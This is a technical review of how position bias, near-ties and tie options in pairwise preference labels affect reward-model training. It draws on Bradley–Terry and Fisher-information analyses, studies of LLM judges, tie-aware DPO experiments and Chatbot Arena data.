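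Even recent work has not directly tested whether reversing the order changes verdicts on near-ties. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that repeated verdicts changed most often on near-ties, even though the order stayed the same. It reversed the order only for a pair of models from different performance tiers, and it recommends swapping the order on near-ties as the next check. Without that check, the instability could be ordinary noise.

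*The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts judges' verdicts to a scale from −2 to 2 and separates preference for a response from preference for a slot. Two judges, DeepSeek and Qwen, had a small bias towards the second slot but still tracked quality, while position dominated the verdicts of a third, Nemotron. Graded verdicts should help, but the paper warns of distortion near the ends of the scale. A response that already receives the top grade can't gain from its position, so even a uniform bias would seem to disappear on the clearest pairs.

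In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts in both orders and estimated one position term for each judge. They found systematic order effects in automated verdicts on summaries that people had rated. Their model, like that of Arnaudo and colleagues, applies the same shift to every pair, so it can't show whether the bias is stronger on close pairs.

### From judges to people

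Watts and colleagues also gave their reversed-order repeats to an automated judge, which was about as consistent as the annotators. But when annotators found hallucinations in both responses, the judge still picked a winner in 87% of cases, while the annotators did so in 53%.

Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar difference. In 57% of the cases where their five best judges all agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label, the judges picked a winner where the annotator had declared a tie. A near-tie for a human can thus be an easy decision for a judge. Researchers who want to study how people judge near-ties should not rely on a judge to select the pairs.

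Automated judges are also a poor guide to which side people will favour. On the pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, GPT-4's lean to the first answer rose from 25 points to about 44 when Zheng and colleagues asked for scores instead of a verdict. When they added three example judgments to the original prompt, GPT-4 favoured the second answer by 2.5 points. They suspect the bias may come from training data or from the models' left-to-right processing of text, so its causes may also differ from those in people.

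The shape of the effect may not carry over either, because strong judges are much less noisy than people. A judge with a constant shift of b and no noise would change its verdict on every pair with a gap smaller than b and on no others, so it would look exactly like a judge that uses position only to break ties. If the judge were as noisy as people were in the three-day repeats of the memory study, the same shift would affect some choices at much larger gaps and blur the boundary between close and clear pairs.

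## How much a near-tie label tells a reward model

In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative when the two responses are equally good. Developers often treat labels on near-ties as noise, since an annotator who finds two responses equally good might as well choose at random. Both views can be right, because a label may help measure the gap between two responses without reliably identifying the better one or improving the trained model.

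### Measuring the gap, picking the winner and improving the model

Fisher information measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity, here the utility gap d. Write p for the probability that an annotator chooses response A, and p′ for the rate at which p rises with the gap. Then:

Fisher information = p′² / (p × (1 − p))

Standard error of the gap after n labels ≈ 1 / √(n × Fisher information)

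In the Bradley–Terry model p′ equals p(1 − p), so the Fisher information is also p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. With a hundred labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.20 if the responses were equal and 0.47 if the gap were 3. The estimate is more precise for close pairs because their win rates change more with the gap. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.5 increases A's win rate from 50% to 62%, while raising it from 3 to 3.5 increases it only from 95% to 97%.

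Even a precise estimate of a small gap may not show which response is better. At a gap of 0.2, one label identifies the better response 55% of the time, compared with 95% at a gap of 3. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed, which implies that no method can be right 95% of the time at a gap of 0.2 with fewer than 82 labels. A simple majority vote would need about 270. A near-tie label is noise in this sense, but mistakes about near-ties also do little harm. If a reward model reverses a pair with a gap of 0.2, the response it prefers is only 0.2 units worse.

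A reward model learns how features of the text contribute to the score, rather than estimating a separate gap for every pair, so a label's value for training depends on how much information it gives about those contributions. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a study of how to choose pairs for annotation, applies Fisher information to the reward model's parameters. It concludes that the pairs should cover a wide range of differences and have win probabilities that are not too close to 0 or 1.

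Suppose that only accuracy matters, and that each unit of accuracy adds 1 to the score. If two responses differ in accuracy by x units, one label adds p(1 − p) × x² to the information about the weight of accuracy, where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.01 at a difference of 0.2 and 0.20 at a difference of 1. It peaks at 0.44 at a difference of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A label on a near-tie, where the two responses are about equally accurate, therefore adds almost no information about that weight.

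A reward model can learn a lot from a near-tie between two very different responses. Suppose accuracy and friendliness both matter, and A is 3 units more accurate while B is 3 units friendlier. If annotators split evenly, the two qualities must have about the same weight. Each label contributes 0.25 × 3², or 2.25, to the information about the difference between the weights. A near-tie is therefore more useful when the responses have different strengths that balance than when they are nearly the same.

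### Position bias costs little, guessing costs more

These figures assume that annotators respond only to content. In the constant-shift model, an analyst who knows the order can allow for the shift b, and the information between two equally good responses is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at b, written σ′(b). If the order was random and nobody recorded it, the analyst sees only A's average win rate over the two orders. That average is 50% at a gap of zero, but it rises with the gap at a rate of σ′(b) instead of 0.25. The formula then gives:

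Order known: Fisher information = σ′(b)

Order unknown: Fisher information = 4 × σ′(b)²

With b = 0.2, a placement effect of 10 points, a label keeps 99% of the maximum information if the analyst knows the order and 98% otherwise, so precision barely falls. With b = 1, a placement effect of 46 points, it keeps 79% and 62%, respectively. If the 38-point effect in the tasting of identical wines came from a constant shift, a label would keep about 86% and 73%.

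Guessing is more expensive. In the undecided-guess model, averaging over the two orders gives:

P(A chosen) = Φ(d − δ) + U(d)/2

Fisher information at d = 0: 4 × φ(δ)²

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The information is 0.64 with no undecided zone, 0.50 with δ = 0.5 and 0.23 with δ = 1. The undecided zone reduces the information by 22% at δ = 0.5 and by 63% at δ = 1. The maximum is 0.64 instead of 0.25 because the noise in this model has a smaller spread, so only the proportional losses are comparable.

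The probability of guessing the first response, γ, cancels out of the formula. An annotator who guesses each side equally often therefore loses as much information as one who always guesses the first response, although only the latter shows a placement effect. If the analyst knows the order of the responses, the biased annotator's labels are more useful than the unbiased one's. The biased annotator picks the second response only after judging it better, so the analyst can trust those choices more.

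The table shows how much of the maximum information a label keeps when the two responses are equally good.

| Annotator's behaviour | Placement effect (points) | Information kept, order known | Information kept, order unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift, b = 0.2 | 10.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Constant shift, b = 1 | 46.2 | 79% | 62% |
| Undecided zone δ = 0.5, guesses split evenly | 0.0 | 78% | 78% |
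| Undecided zone δ = 0.5, 60% of guesses go to the first response | 7.7 | 78% | 78% |
| Undecided zone δ = 0.5, all guesses go to the first response | 38.3 | 91% | 78% |
| Undecided zone δ = 1, 55.6% of guesses go to the first response | 7.7 | 37% | 37% |
| Careless clicks on 10% of pairs, all on the first response | 10.0 | 82% | 81% |

In this table, placement effects of 8 to 10 points occur with losses from 1% to 63%, so a modest placement effect is a poor measure of how much information a dataset has lost. If the effect comes from guessing, the guesses cause most of the loss, and removing the lean without removing the guesses would recover almost nothing. A tie option could recover some of the loss because it separates guesses from judgments. Position itself causes a substantial loss only when the shift is strong, as with b = 1.

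Unlike guesses, careless clicks also affect clear pairs, where they do proportionally more harm. If annotators click carelessly on a tenth of the pairs and the order is unknown, a label keeps 81% of the available information when the responses are equal but only 44% when the gap is 3. Careful annotators rarely choose the worse response at that gap, so a few accidental choices make the gap look much smaller.

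### An even split can hide a large difference

Annotators may also split evenly because they have missed something. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In the second kind, one response is much better, but annotators would have to work to see why. Write Δ for the difference that a careful reader would find, β for how strongly that difference affects the choice, and η for a default tendency such as a pull towards one position. Xing's model is:

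Log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Fisher information about Δ = β² × p(1 − p)

The two medical answers differ only in the dose, 5 mg or 50 mg. If the correct dose is worth 4 units more, the true difference Δ is 4. Annotators who don't know the drug may barely react to the difference, so β might be 0.05. The log-odds are then 0.2 and the correct answer wins 55% of the time, as in a real near-tie with a gap of 0.2 and full attention (β = 1). But each label carries 400 times less information about Δ. More labels of the same kind don't help, because they determine only the product of β and Δ.

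Hidden differences can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. At one strength of the effect, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times. The Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts B above A. A reward model could make the same mistake without any position bias.

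Response times might help identify near-ties. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single response time carried a little information about the size of that difference (0.035 bits), far more than a single choice did (0.0001 bits). Annotation platforms could record response times at almost no cost.

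The experiment varied the size of the difference but not how hard it was to notice. An annotator who overlooks a wrong dose may answer quickly and confidently, so a short response time would not rule out a missed difference. The most responsive participants responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least responsive. A pair can therefore be a clear case for one annotator and a near-tie for another, even when the true difference is known.

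The study also recorded where people looked. For bars with the same gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of actual quality. If annotators spend longer on the left response, a similar mechanism could produce a constant shift toward it. But as Xing acknowledges, people may also look longer at the option they already prefer.

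### How the labels change a trained model

When developers randomise the order but train on winners and losers alone, position bias makes the learned gaps too small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work this out for automated judges that follow the constant-shift model. Write D for the placement effect between equally good responses, as a fraction. Near a gap of zero:

Learned gap ≈ true gap × (1 − D²)

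A placement effect of 10 points shrinks the gap a reward model learns between two responses by 1%, and one of 46 points shrinks it by 21%. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has a placement effect of 80 points, which shrinks the gap by 64%. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the answers doesn't prevent this, because the average win rate still changes too little with the difference in quality.

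To test the formula, Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions. They then measured how strongly its verdicts followed quality on different questions, with and without a position term in the model. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the observed shrinkage was close to the prediction, with an average ratio of 1.03 between the two. These results support the formula, but the data came from language models, so they don't show how large the effect is in people.

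Guessing also shrinks the learned gap, even when annotators favour neither side. Near a gap of zero, it multiplies the slope of the win rate by e^(−δ²/2), so an undecided zone with δ = 0.5 shrinks the learned gap by about 12% and one with δ = 1 by 39%. Both reductions are far larger than the 1% caused by a 10-point constant shift.

If all gaps shrink by the same proportion, the order of the responses doesn't change, and the developer can compensate in the next stage by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Uneven shrinkage is more troublesome. If annotators guess often about factual accuracy but rarely about friendliness, the reward model will give accuracy too little weight relative to friendliness.

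Shrinkage can also make a useful annotator look unreliable. In one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, the judge Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 for sensitivity to quality under a model without a position term, but 15th when the term was included. A developer who weights people by how closely their choices follow the consensus could similarly underrate a careful reader who has a strong habit of choosing one side.

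An unbalanced order creates a different problem, because the reward model then credits whichever responses occupy the favoured slot. Suppose that b = 0.2 and that two models are equally good, but that one of them appears on the left in 70% of comparisons. It wins 52% of the time and appears better by about 0.08. If it always appears on the left, its false advantage is the full 0.2. In general, for small shifts:

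False advantage ≈ b × (share on the left − share on the right)

Doubling the shift doubles the error from an unbalanced order but roughly quadruples the shrinkage under a balanced one. For a modest shift, balancing the order therefore removes the larger error and leaves the smaller one. Without balance, the shift can also favor the worse response more often than the better one. In one worked example by Liu and colleagues, where the shift is 1 and the better response appears first in only 40% of comparisons, the learned gaps fall to 53% of their true size.

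Reward models usually receive the text of the responses without the names of the models that wrote them. They would therefore learn to reward whatever distinguishes the favoured model's writing, such as longer answers or more bullet points, and repeat the error when scoring new responses. If stronger models did supply Response 2 more often in HelpSteer2-Preference, a bias towards Response 2 would inflate the apparent advantage of their style.

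A good fit would not rule out the error. Xing points out that if a default always favours the same items, the Bradley–Terry model can represent it perfectly as part of their scores. This applies both to a model whose responses always appear on the left and to a familiar format that annotators choose out of habit.

Showing a model equally often on each side doesn't guarantee that position bias cancels out either. Suppose one annotator favours the left response and always sees model M on the left, while another favours the right response and always sees M on the right. M appears on each side equally often, but it benefits from position in every comparison. Software should therefore randomise the sides separately for each annotator and each pair.

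Even proper randomisation leaves small imbalances by chance. Arnaudo and colleagues show that the resulting error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. For a model that appears in 100 comparisons, the share in which it is on the left will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points, which creates a false advantage of about 0.02 when b = 0.2.

Placement can bias individual labels, but the reward model can still average out the error across responses with similar features. A model that memorises individual labels would instead learn some of the errors caused by placement.

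### Repeat judgments after three days

If labels on close pairs are less reliable, annotators should contradict themselves more often when they see those pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a small test. The ten participants who returned after three days repeated 75 comparisons in total. They preferred the same response again in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had originally called it "slightly better" (58.6%) and 34 of the 46 where they had called it "much better" (73.9%).

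The difference is in the expected direction but too uncertain to support strong conclusions. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% intervals are 41% to 75% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones, and the interval for the difference is −7 to 37 points. But the same ten people supplied all the answers, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

A baseline of 50% is a little too high for random answers. Agreement meant preferring the same response again, so a participant who switched to "about the same" would have counted as inconsistent. Someone who chose at random and sometimes picked "about the same" would therefore agree with their earlier choice less than half the time.

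Agreement also understates how often a person would choose their usual favourite. Someone who picks one response with probability p on each occasion gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If we ignore ties and treat all pairs with the same strength rating as alike, the two agreement rates correspond to choosing the favourite about 71% and 85% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are score gaps of roughly 0.9 and 1.7, so many of the "slightly better" pairs were probably not near-ties. This is plausible because a program had selected pairs with substantial differences.

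A slight preference is a less reliable guide to the participant's usual favourite than a strong one, but its label gives more information about the size of the gap (0.21 against 0.13). Because of the low agreement, the study tested its models only on strong preferences, which makes sense when the aim is a reliable answer to test against.

According to the paper, participants judged stored response pairs with their earlier choices hidden, but it does not report whether each response stayed on the same side. A consistent habit of choosing one side would have increased agreement between earlier and later choices if the sides stayed the same, making the habit look like a stable preference, and reduced agreement if the sides changed.

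A modest habit of choosing one side would have raised agreement only slightly. If two responses are equally good and shown in the same order, a placement effect of 10 points produces 50.5% agreement, half a point above the 50% expected without one. For agreement to reach 58.6%, a participant would have to choose the same side about 71% of the time, a placement effect of about 41 points. An average effect that large seems unlikely, but some of the ten participants may have strongly favored opposite sides.

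A preference for one side can last for days. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* describes an experiment in which people chose between two images and then moved a joystick left or right to continue, with no advantage to either side. It reports that side choices were stable on consecutive days, including when the images were identical. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* found that making the stimuli easier to tell apart reduced side biases in forced choices but not in free ones. If people judge response pairs similarly, a lasting side bias would inflate agreement mainly on close pairs, where agreement is already lowest.

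A better repeat study would control which side each response appears on. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this for judgments of how similar two responses were. Each of its eight annotators saw three pairs again with the sides reversed, at least 12 items after the first showing. A preference study could reverse half of its repeats and leave the others unchanged.

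### Random votes and missing preferences

Labels that contain no information can move a model several places in a public ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random labels, recalculated the ranking and followed three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th of 64 models and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

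Moves of five places are less serious than they sound because the ranking was already imprecise. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, or fewer than about 1,900 each on average. With 1,900 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, and replacing a tenth of the votes would typically move it by another half a point by chance alone. The two models also moved in opposite directions, which suggests chance reshuffling among closely ranked models rather than a consistent advantage for either.

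The simulation also overstates the damage from guesses on near-ties. Zhao and colleagues spread the random labels over all comparisons, including those with a clear winner, as careless voters would. Someone who guesses only on near-ties replaces one almost even choice with another, so the expected win rate hardly changes. The order of the responses doesn't affect this argument if the software assigns the sides at random.

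Zhao and colleagues treat votes on subjective questions separately and call them "arbitrary". They asked four computer science undergraduates to rate essays by different models on criteria such as reasoning and writing style, with unlimited time. Agreement was very low (Fleiss' kappa from −0.12 to 0.27). Yet they argue that such votes are not noise, because an even split on many questions shows that two models perform about equally well. This is the Bradley–Terry view of a near-tie, in which even a random-looking label helps measure a small gap.

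The argument assumes that the voters have compared the responses and that the even split reflects their quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*, arguing that annotators sometimes have no preference and answer only because the task demands it. Survey researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and may form a different one on another day.

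Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM participant who saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer at least 15 points differently, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

These shares don't show how often annotators lack preferences, because the analysis began with inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on the content, so it isn't independent evidence of what participants were thinking. A greeting offers little basis for a rating, but the person who scored it 10 and then 100 might still reliably prefer it to a rude reply. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than making an abstract judgment, and that preferences are probably stable when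 the quality difference is clear.

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that inconsistent choices are simply weak preferences. They accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. But they worry that the usual models treat an annotator the same way who has no preference, or whose choices follow irrelevant features such as presentation order. Randomising the order largely addresses the second case but does not help when an annotator has no preference.

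When labelers have no preference between two responses and choose at random, their choices train the reward model to give the responses similar scores. That is correct if careful readers would also be indifferent, but it harms the model if they would see an important difference. The labels and the placement effect can look identical in both cases.

Developers could have experts check a sample of evenly split pairs for missed errors. They could also improve one response slightly and ask new annotators to compare the pair. If the improved response's share of votes rises, people are responding to quality even though they are nearly indifferent. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 800 votes before the change and 800 after, so this test would have to combine many pairs.

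## Letting annotators declare a tie

In a forced choice, an annotator who can't decide has to guess, and the responses' positions may determine the guess. A tie option lets the annotator report being undecided instead. Whether this helps depends on how often annotators are undecided, what the developer does with the ties, and whether the option makes annotators read less carefully.

### What the third answer adds

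When there are three possible answers, each contributes a term to the Fisher information, namely the squared rate at which its probability changes with the gap, divided by that probability. Between two equally good responses, a tie is as likely as it can be, so a tiny change in the gap leaves its probability where it was and its term is zero. In the undecided-guess model, the two winning answers then give:

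Fisher information at d = 0: 2 × φ(δ)² / Φ(−δ)

This comes to 0.80 for an undecided zone of δ = 0.5 and 0.74 for δ = 1, compared with 0.50 and 0.23 for a forced choice with evenly split guesses. The ratio between the formats depends only on the share of annotators who have a preference. With δ = 0.5, 62% of them have a preference between two equal responses, so 100 forced choices are equivalent to 62 judgments with a tie option. With δ = 1, they are equivalent to 32.

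The figures with a tie option are even higher than the 0.64 that a forced choice would give if annotators were never undecided. A forced choice records only which response seemed better. With a tie option, a vote for A also shows that A seemed better by more than the threshold.

When the gap between the two responses is not zero, ties also provide information, because they become rarer as the gap grows. The table shows how much information one judgment provides under four arrangements.

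| Undecided zone and gap | Forced choice | Ties discarded | Ties as half a win | Ties modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5, d = 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| δ = 0.5, d = 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| δ = 1, d = 0 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| δ = 1, d = 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Discarding ties loses no information when the two responses are equal, but at a gap of 1 it leaves slightly less information than a forced choice would have. A developer who lets annotators declare ties and then discards them may therefore gain nothing on such pairs. Counting each tie as half a win for each response keeps almost all the information.

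All of these figures assume that the analyst knows the width of the undecided zone and that it is the same for every annotator. An analyst can estimate a shared width from many pairs. But if one annotator declares a tie at the slightest doubt and another almost never does, the analyst needs enough judgments from each to estimate their zones separately. The very different tie rates for Hindi and French in PRIMEAPE may be due as much to the annotators' standards as to the texts.

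### The case for forcing a choice

The calculation also assumes that annotators read just as carefully whether or not they can declare a tie. Developers who withhold the option doubt this. Wang and colleagues left "equally good" out of HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. They also found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which they take as a sign that preferences can separate responses more finely than ratings do. The figure might seem to justify the forced choice as well.

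That figure is weaker support than it appears, because the rule for combining answers can make guesses look consistent. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar of three to five answers. If every annotator tossed a coin and answered "slightly better" for whichever response came up, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would. Some of the 45.5% surely reflects real preferences, but we can't tell how much from the percentage alone.

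Zheng and colleagues gave their human raters on MT-Bench a tie button but told them to "use the tie button sparsely" and not to let the order of the responses influence them. Raters who lacked confidence could skip up to five questions.

Such an instruction probably brings back some of the guesses. With δ = 0.5, if half of the undecided raters guess anyway and split evenly between the sides, the information at a gap of zero falls from 0.80 to 0.61. If 60% of these guesses instead go to the first response, the placement effect among the decisive votes is 4.7 points. It is 7.7 points in a forced choice and zero when every undecided rater declares a tie.

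The instruction, or removing the tie option altogether, could still be worthwhile if it made raters read more closely. Suppose a forced choice eliminated indecision but left the noise in people's judgments unchanged. A label on two equal responses would then carry 0.64, compared with 0.80 when ties are allowed. If closer reading also cut the standard deviation of the noise by about 11%, the forced choice would reach 0.80 too. The gap would also close if annotators pressed "tie" to save effort on about a fifth of pairs, whatever the content, because the 0.80 would fall to 0.64.

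Both changes are plausible in size, so theory can't settle the dispute. Settling it would take an experiment that uses the same pairs throughout and either gives only some annotators a tie option or varies the wording of the instruction. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on model responses. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report a comparison with another format.

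The nearest evidence comes from an automated judge. *GenArena* (2026), a framework in which a model compares the output of image generators, tested its judge with and without a tie option on comparisons that people had also labelled. The judge declared a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. Forcing it to choose raised its accuracy on those cases by 29.0 points to 83.9%. The paper attributes the ties to "laziness bias".

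Much of that improvement comes from the scoring. A tie is always marked wrong when people saw a winner, so replacing each tie with a coin toss would have added about 20 points. The other 9 points suggest that the judge could identify the response people preferred in some of the pairs it had called ties. If its other verdicts didn't change, it picked the right winner in roughly 73% of all the pairs it had called ties. The comparison also leaves out the pairs that people called ties, where a judge forced to choose has to name a winner even though people saw none. And a language model's tendency to settle for the easy answer is weak evidence of how paid annotators behave. In food tests, many people do the opposite and state a preference between identical samples even when "no preference" is an option.

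The wording of the option matters too. In an early trial for *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024), GPT-4 compared German answers and could choose either model or a tie. It declared so many ties that the researchers could not tell whether the answers were equally good or equally bad. Their later human evaluation had a separate button for two unhelpful answers.

### Dropping ties, splitting them or modelling them

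Developers can drop declared ties, give them a 50% label or build them into the preference model. Dropping them is simplest but can distort the learned gaps. With a symmetric undecided zone, the better response wins a larger share of the decisive votes than it would if nobody were undecided. An analyst who ignores the zone would overestimate small gaps by 43% when δ = 0.5 and by 91% when δ = 1. Under Davidson's model, the decisive votes follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, so dropping ties causes no distortion. Whether dropping ties is safe therefore depends on which model fits the annotators better.

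Dropping ties can also make an evaluation seem to need fewer judgments than it does. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 21.1% among the most evenly matched pairs, and ties became less common as the winning margin grew (a correlation of −0.575). The paper recalculated the margins with ties dropped, with ties as half votes, and with ties counted against one of the models. Close pairs needed thousands of judgments under every rule, and dropping ties gave the most optimistic estimates. At a tie rate of 21.1%, a developer needs about 1,270 judgments to get 1,000 decisive votes.

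A 50% label treats a tie as half a win for each response. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) justifies labels between 0 and 1 by interpreting an annotator's graded answer as the probability that one response is better across the population, and it extends the usual training objective to such answers. "About the same" fits naturally at 50%. Labeling ties 50% gives the same average win rate as having undecided annotators toss a fair coin, so it shrinks small gaps by the same 12% or 39% as guessing does. However, it avoids the randomness of the coin and stops position from deciding the label.

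Developers who want the score gaps between responses on the right scale can model ties directly with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people perceive ties but have to pick a winner, a standard reward model will misjudge the strength of their preferences. The paper used simulated ties, so its results show what follows if the tie model is right, but not whether people's judgments fit it.

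The choice of method also affects how strongly a tie pulls two scores together. Suppose a reward model scores one of two tied responses 1 unit higher than the other. A 50% label pushes the difference towards zero with a strength of 0.23. The strength is 0.37 under Rao–Kupper and 0.12 under Davidson when both models assume that equally scored responses tie half the time. If the data instead record an arbitrary winner, and that winner is the higher-scored response, training pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27.

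### Training experiments with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the language model is to write it than it was at the start of training. A setting called β controls how strongly training discourages the model from drifting away from the model it started from.

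Chen and colleagues reported that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed in 2024, so they made their own tied pairs. For translation into English, a model produced 32 versions of each Chinese or French sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French. For summarisation, they trained a model on all the human comparisons in the TL;DR dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest score difference for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs (15%).

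The table gives each method's best result over the values of β they tried. It leaves out one Chinese run with a higher BLEURT score because the model had learned to write translations three times too long. The last column is the share of summaries that an automated judge preferred to human-written ones.

| Method and training pairs | Chinese, BLEURT | French, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
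| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 76.5 | 71.5% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 76.4 | 69.5% |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 68.0% |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 71.5% |

Each win rate rests on 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences in the last column are too small to rank the methods. The differences are much larger when all three methods use β = 0.3. Ordinary DPO with tied pairs won 58.6%, Rao–Kupper 68.0% and Davidson 68.8%. But the same β did not hold the methods equally close to the starting model, and the two tie versions had drifted about three and five times as far from it as ordinary DPO had.

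Chen and colleagues emphasise that the tie models reach a given quality with less drift than DPO on clear pairs. On Chinese, for example, the Rao–Kupper version scored 67.1 with less than half the drift. On French, though, its best BLEURT score came with translations 20% longer than the references and a score of 31.4 on BLEU, an older metric based on matching phrases. Models trained on clear pairs alone reached nearly the same BLEURT score with translations of the right length and a BLEU score of about 39. The Davidson version had less trouble with length at its best settings.

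One of their checks is relevant to labels that position has decided. They reversed every label on the tied summaries and trained ordinary DPO again at β = 0.3. Its win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within chance. The direction of these labels therefore had no detectable value for training, as one would expect if annotators had guessed, whether by position or at random.

Training only on clear pairs also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues tested the translation models on 3,980 new tied pairs, each constructed so that the two translations were nearly equal. Models trained without ties mostly gave one translation a nearly 100% probability of being preferred, apparently because they had learned to predict a large difference for every pair. At β = 0.1, a classifier based on such a model recognised 33% of the ties, compared with 72% for the Rao–Kupper version.

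Two papers from 2026 handle ties without asking annotators about them. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks several responses to each prompt and places those with identical preference signals in the same layer of a graph. Training compares responses in different layers and ignores differences within a layer. A tied response can still contribute to training through comparisons with better and worse ones, which is not possible when each prompt has only two responses. The paper reports better results on reasoning and programming tasks than with pairwise training.

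*PLC-DPO* (2026) instead estimates how likely each label is to be correct, reversed or really a tie. The researchers added ties labelled as wins to the training data, then compared the method with ordinary DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO's average win rate rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% when they made up 30% of the data. Some of that rise may come from ordinary DPO getting worse, since it also trained on the mislabelled ties.

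The method was poor at recognising individual ties. On average, a version trained without added ties gave exact ties a 9.4% probability of being ties and ordinary pairs 8.4%. Given one pair of each kind, it would assign the exact tie the higher probability only 62% of the time. So software may limit the damage from disguised ties, but it can't yet replace an annotator's statement that two responses are about equal.

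None of these experiments used ties that people had declared, but data for such a test now exist. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2025 Chatbot Arena release with 135,634 votes on newer models. The release includes ties and the text of both answers.

### Similar answers tie more often and split more decisively

Bakshi and colleagues mainly studied the older Arena log of 1.8 million votes, and asked whether related models behave as their Bradley–Terry scores predict. Before looking at any votes, they sorted pairs of models into versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from one lab, and unrelated models. They then added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

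Log-odds of i beating j = k × (score of i − score of j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1 by definition. A k above 1 means the votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. With ties dropped, k was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

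Related models also tied more often. Voters declared a tie in 44% of contests between versions and 43% between sizes, but in 35% between unrelated models. (These rates are much higher than the 21.1% in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, possibly because the two studies treat "both are bad" votes differently.) Related models tend to be close in strength, which explains part of the difference. But when pairs were grouped into four bands by closeness, different sizes tied more often than unrelated models in all four bands, and different versions did in three.

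An undecided zone can explain why the same pairs produce both more ties and more decisive votes. Two similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ, which makes the comparison less noisy. With less noise, the perceived difference stays inside the undecided zone more often when the gap is tiny, and the better answer wins more reliably when the gap is larger.

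A rough calculation supports this explanation. If we treat the models as equally strong, tie rates of 35% and 44% imply that the noise is about 22% smaller for versions of one model. That reduction alone would make k about 1.39 with ties dropped and 1.20 with ties counted as half wins, close to the 1.37 and 1.19 that Bakshi and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the tie rates mix pairs with different gaps and probably include "both are bad" votes. Bakshi and colleagues mention a statistical model of this type but leave it for later work.

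Another possible explanation is that voters differ in how much they care about qualities that related models share, which could produce the same pattern without anyone comparing details. Each Arena prompt received only one vote, so we can't use the log to tell the two explanations apart. The estimate for versions also rests on only 17 pairs of models. In the 2025 release it was 1.24, but the interval included 1.

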